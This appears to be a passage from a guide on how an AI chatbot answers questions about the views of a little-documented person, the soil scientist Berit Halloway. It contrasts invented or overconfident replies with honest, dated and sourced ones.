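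Examples with less obvious answers would help. lennxa quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell, who advises people writing system prompts to collect messages that the model handles badly, find a prompt that fixes them, and then look for messages where the model misapplies it. An instruction about little-documented people needs testing for both the original failure and misapplication, because a model that stops inventing Halloway's views may also stop reporting what she said in her interview.

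### Replies about Halloway

Suppose first that the farmer asks what Halloway thinks of carbon markets, and the chatbot cannot search and has learned nothing about her. A bad reply would be:

> Halloway has argued that carbon markets can reward farmers for good soil management, provided that measurement is robust.

It sounds careful, but the condition about measurement only qualifies the supposed opinion. It gives no warning that the model has no evidence for that opinion. "Has argued" also implies that she has published the argument somewhere. A better reply would be:

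> I don't have reliable information about Berit Halloway's views on carbon markets, and I can't search from here. She may well have expressed some. Her papers or her local newspaper would be good places to look. I can also explain the main arguments about paying farmers to store carbon in soil.

The opening sentence describes what the model doesn't know, whereas "Halloway has not commented on carbon markets" would be a false claim about her. The offer at the end matters because the general arguments can help the farmer decide whether to enrol his land, even if he never finds out what she thinks. If he instead asked why she supports carbon markets, the reply should begin by stating that the model has no evidence that she does.

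Now suppose that the chatbot can search and finds the interview. "Halloway opposes carbon markets" would be a poor summary, because it widens her remark and drops the date. This is better:

> In a 2019 newspaper interview, the soil scientist Berit Halloway said, "Farmers shouldn't be selling carbon credits. Nobody can measure what the soil is holding." She was talking about farmland, not carbon markets in general. I found nothing more recent, so I don't know whether she still holds that view.

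The model should link to the newspaper page. Quoting both sentences takes only 14 words and keeps her objection next to the remark about measurement. Stating her profession helps distinguish her from the carbon broker with the same name. The last sentence is useful to the farmer because he can ask the scheme's operator how it measures soil carbon now.

When he asks about nuclear power, a search finds nothing. A tempting reply is that Halloway, "as a scientist who works on carbon, is likely to support it as a low-carbon source". The word "likely" doesn't rescue this, because the sentence presents her work as the reason for the prediction, and measuring carbon in fields reveals nothing about her view of reactors. The model should reply:

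> I searched for anything Berit Halloway has said about nuclear power and found nothing, so I don't know what she thinks. Her published work is about carbon in soil.

This answer leaves out other soil scientists because the farmer asked about one person, out of curiosity, and he might apply a figure for her profession to her. "Found nothing" is more accurate than "she has no view", because a search can miss things and she may have opinions she has never published.

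If he then asks for a guess, the figure becomes relevant. "I can't speculate about real people" would be too strict for a harmless question about energy. "She'd say it's worth the cost" would be too confident. Suppose that the model has found a survey in which seven in ten soil scientists favoured nuclear power. It could reply:

> In one survey, seven in ten soil scientists favoured nuclear power. I have no information about Halloway's own view, so I could only estimate a seven in ten chance that she favours it too.

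The claim about the group also needs evidence. If the model has no survey, it should answer that it has no basis for a guess, rather than make up a percentage or present a stereotype of scientists as a finding.

A model can base some predictions on what Halloway has said. If the farmer asks how she would react to a new scheme that measures soil carbon by satellite, the model can reply that she would probably want to know how accurate the measurements are, because she objected in 2019 that nobody could measure soil carbon. The model still has no evidence about whether she would be satisfied.

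Requests to write in her voice need more caution. Suppose that the farmer edits a newsletter and wants 200 words by Halloway on nuclear power. The model could add a note at the top, but every sentence below it would begin from "I", meaning Halloway, and a reader who copied one would have a false quotation. Readers of a parody of a president can usually recognise it because they have heard the president speak. Almost nobody could do the same for Halloway. The model could reply:

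> I'd rather not write opinions on nuclear power under Berit Halloway's name, because I have no record of her views on it and readers could think the opinions were hers. I can write the piece as an unnamed soil scientist, or summarise what she said about farmland credits in 2019.

If the farmer wants to rehearse privately for a meeting with Halloway, the model can play a sceptical soil scientist who raises her recorded objection about measurement. The character should have another name so that nothing in the conversation looks like a statement by her. If Halloway herself wants help with a speech, the model can draft it from the views she supplies, and she can correct it before anyone else reads it.

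Finally, the farmer may paste in a text and ask what Halloway thinks. The usual mistake is to add arguments that other soil scientists make, for example that brokers take too large a share. If he pastes only her two sentences, without a date or a source, a good reply would be:

> In the text you pasted, Halloway says that farmers shouldn't be selling carbon credits and that nobody can measure what the soil is holding. The text has no date and doesn't mention other carbon markets. Do you know when and where it appeared?

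The phrase "in the text you pasted" matters because the model cannot verify the quotation, and the farmer may have copied it from a page that got it wrong. If he also pastes a later article in which she is more favourable to credits, the model should report both statements with their dates instead of blending them into a moderate position she never expressed. If the text is a private email from her, the model can help him understand what she wrote about his farm but should not use it to infer how she votes.
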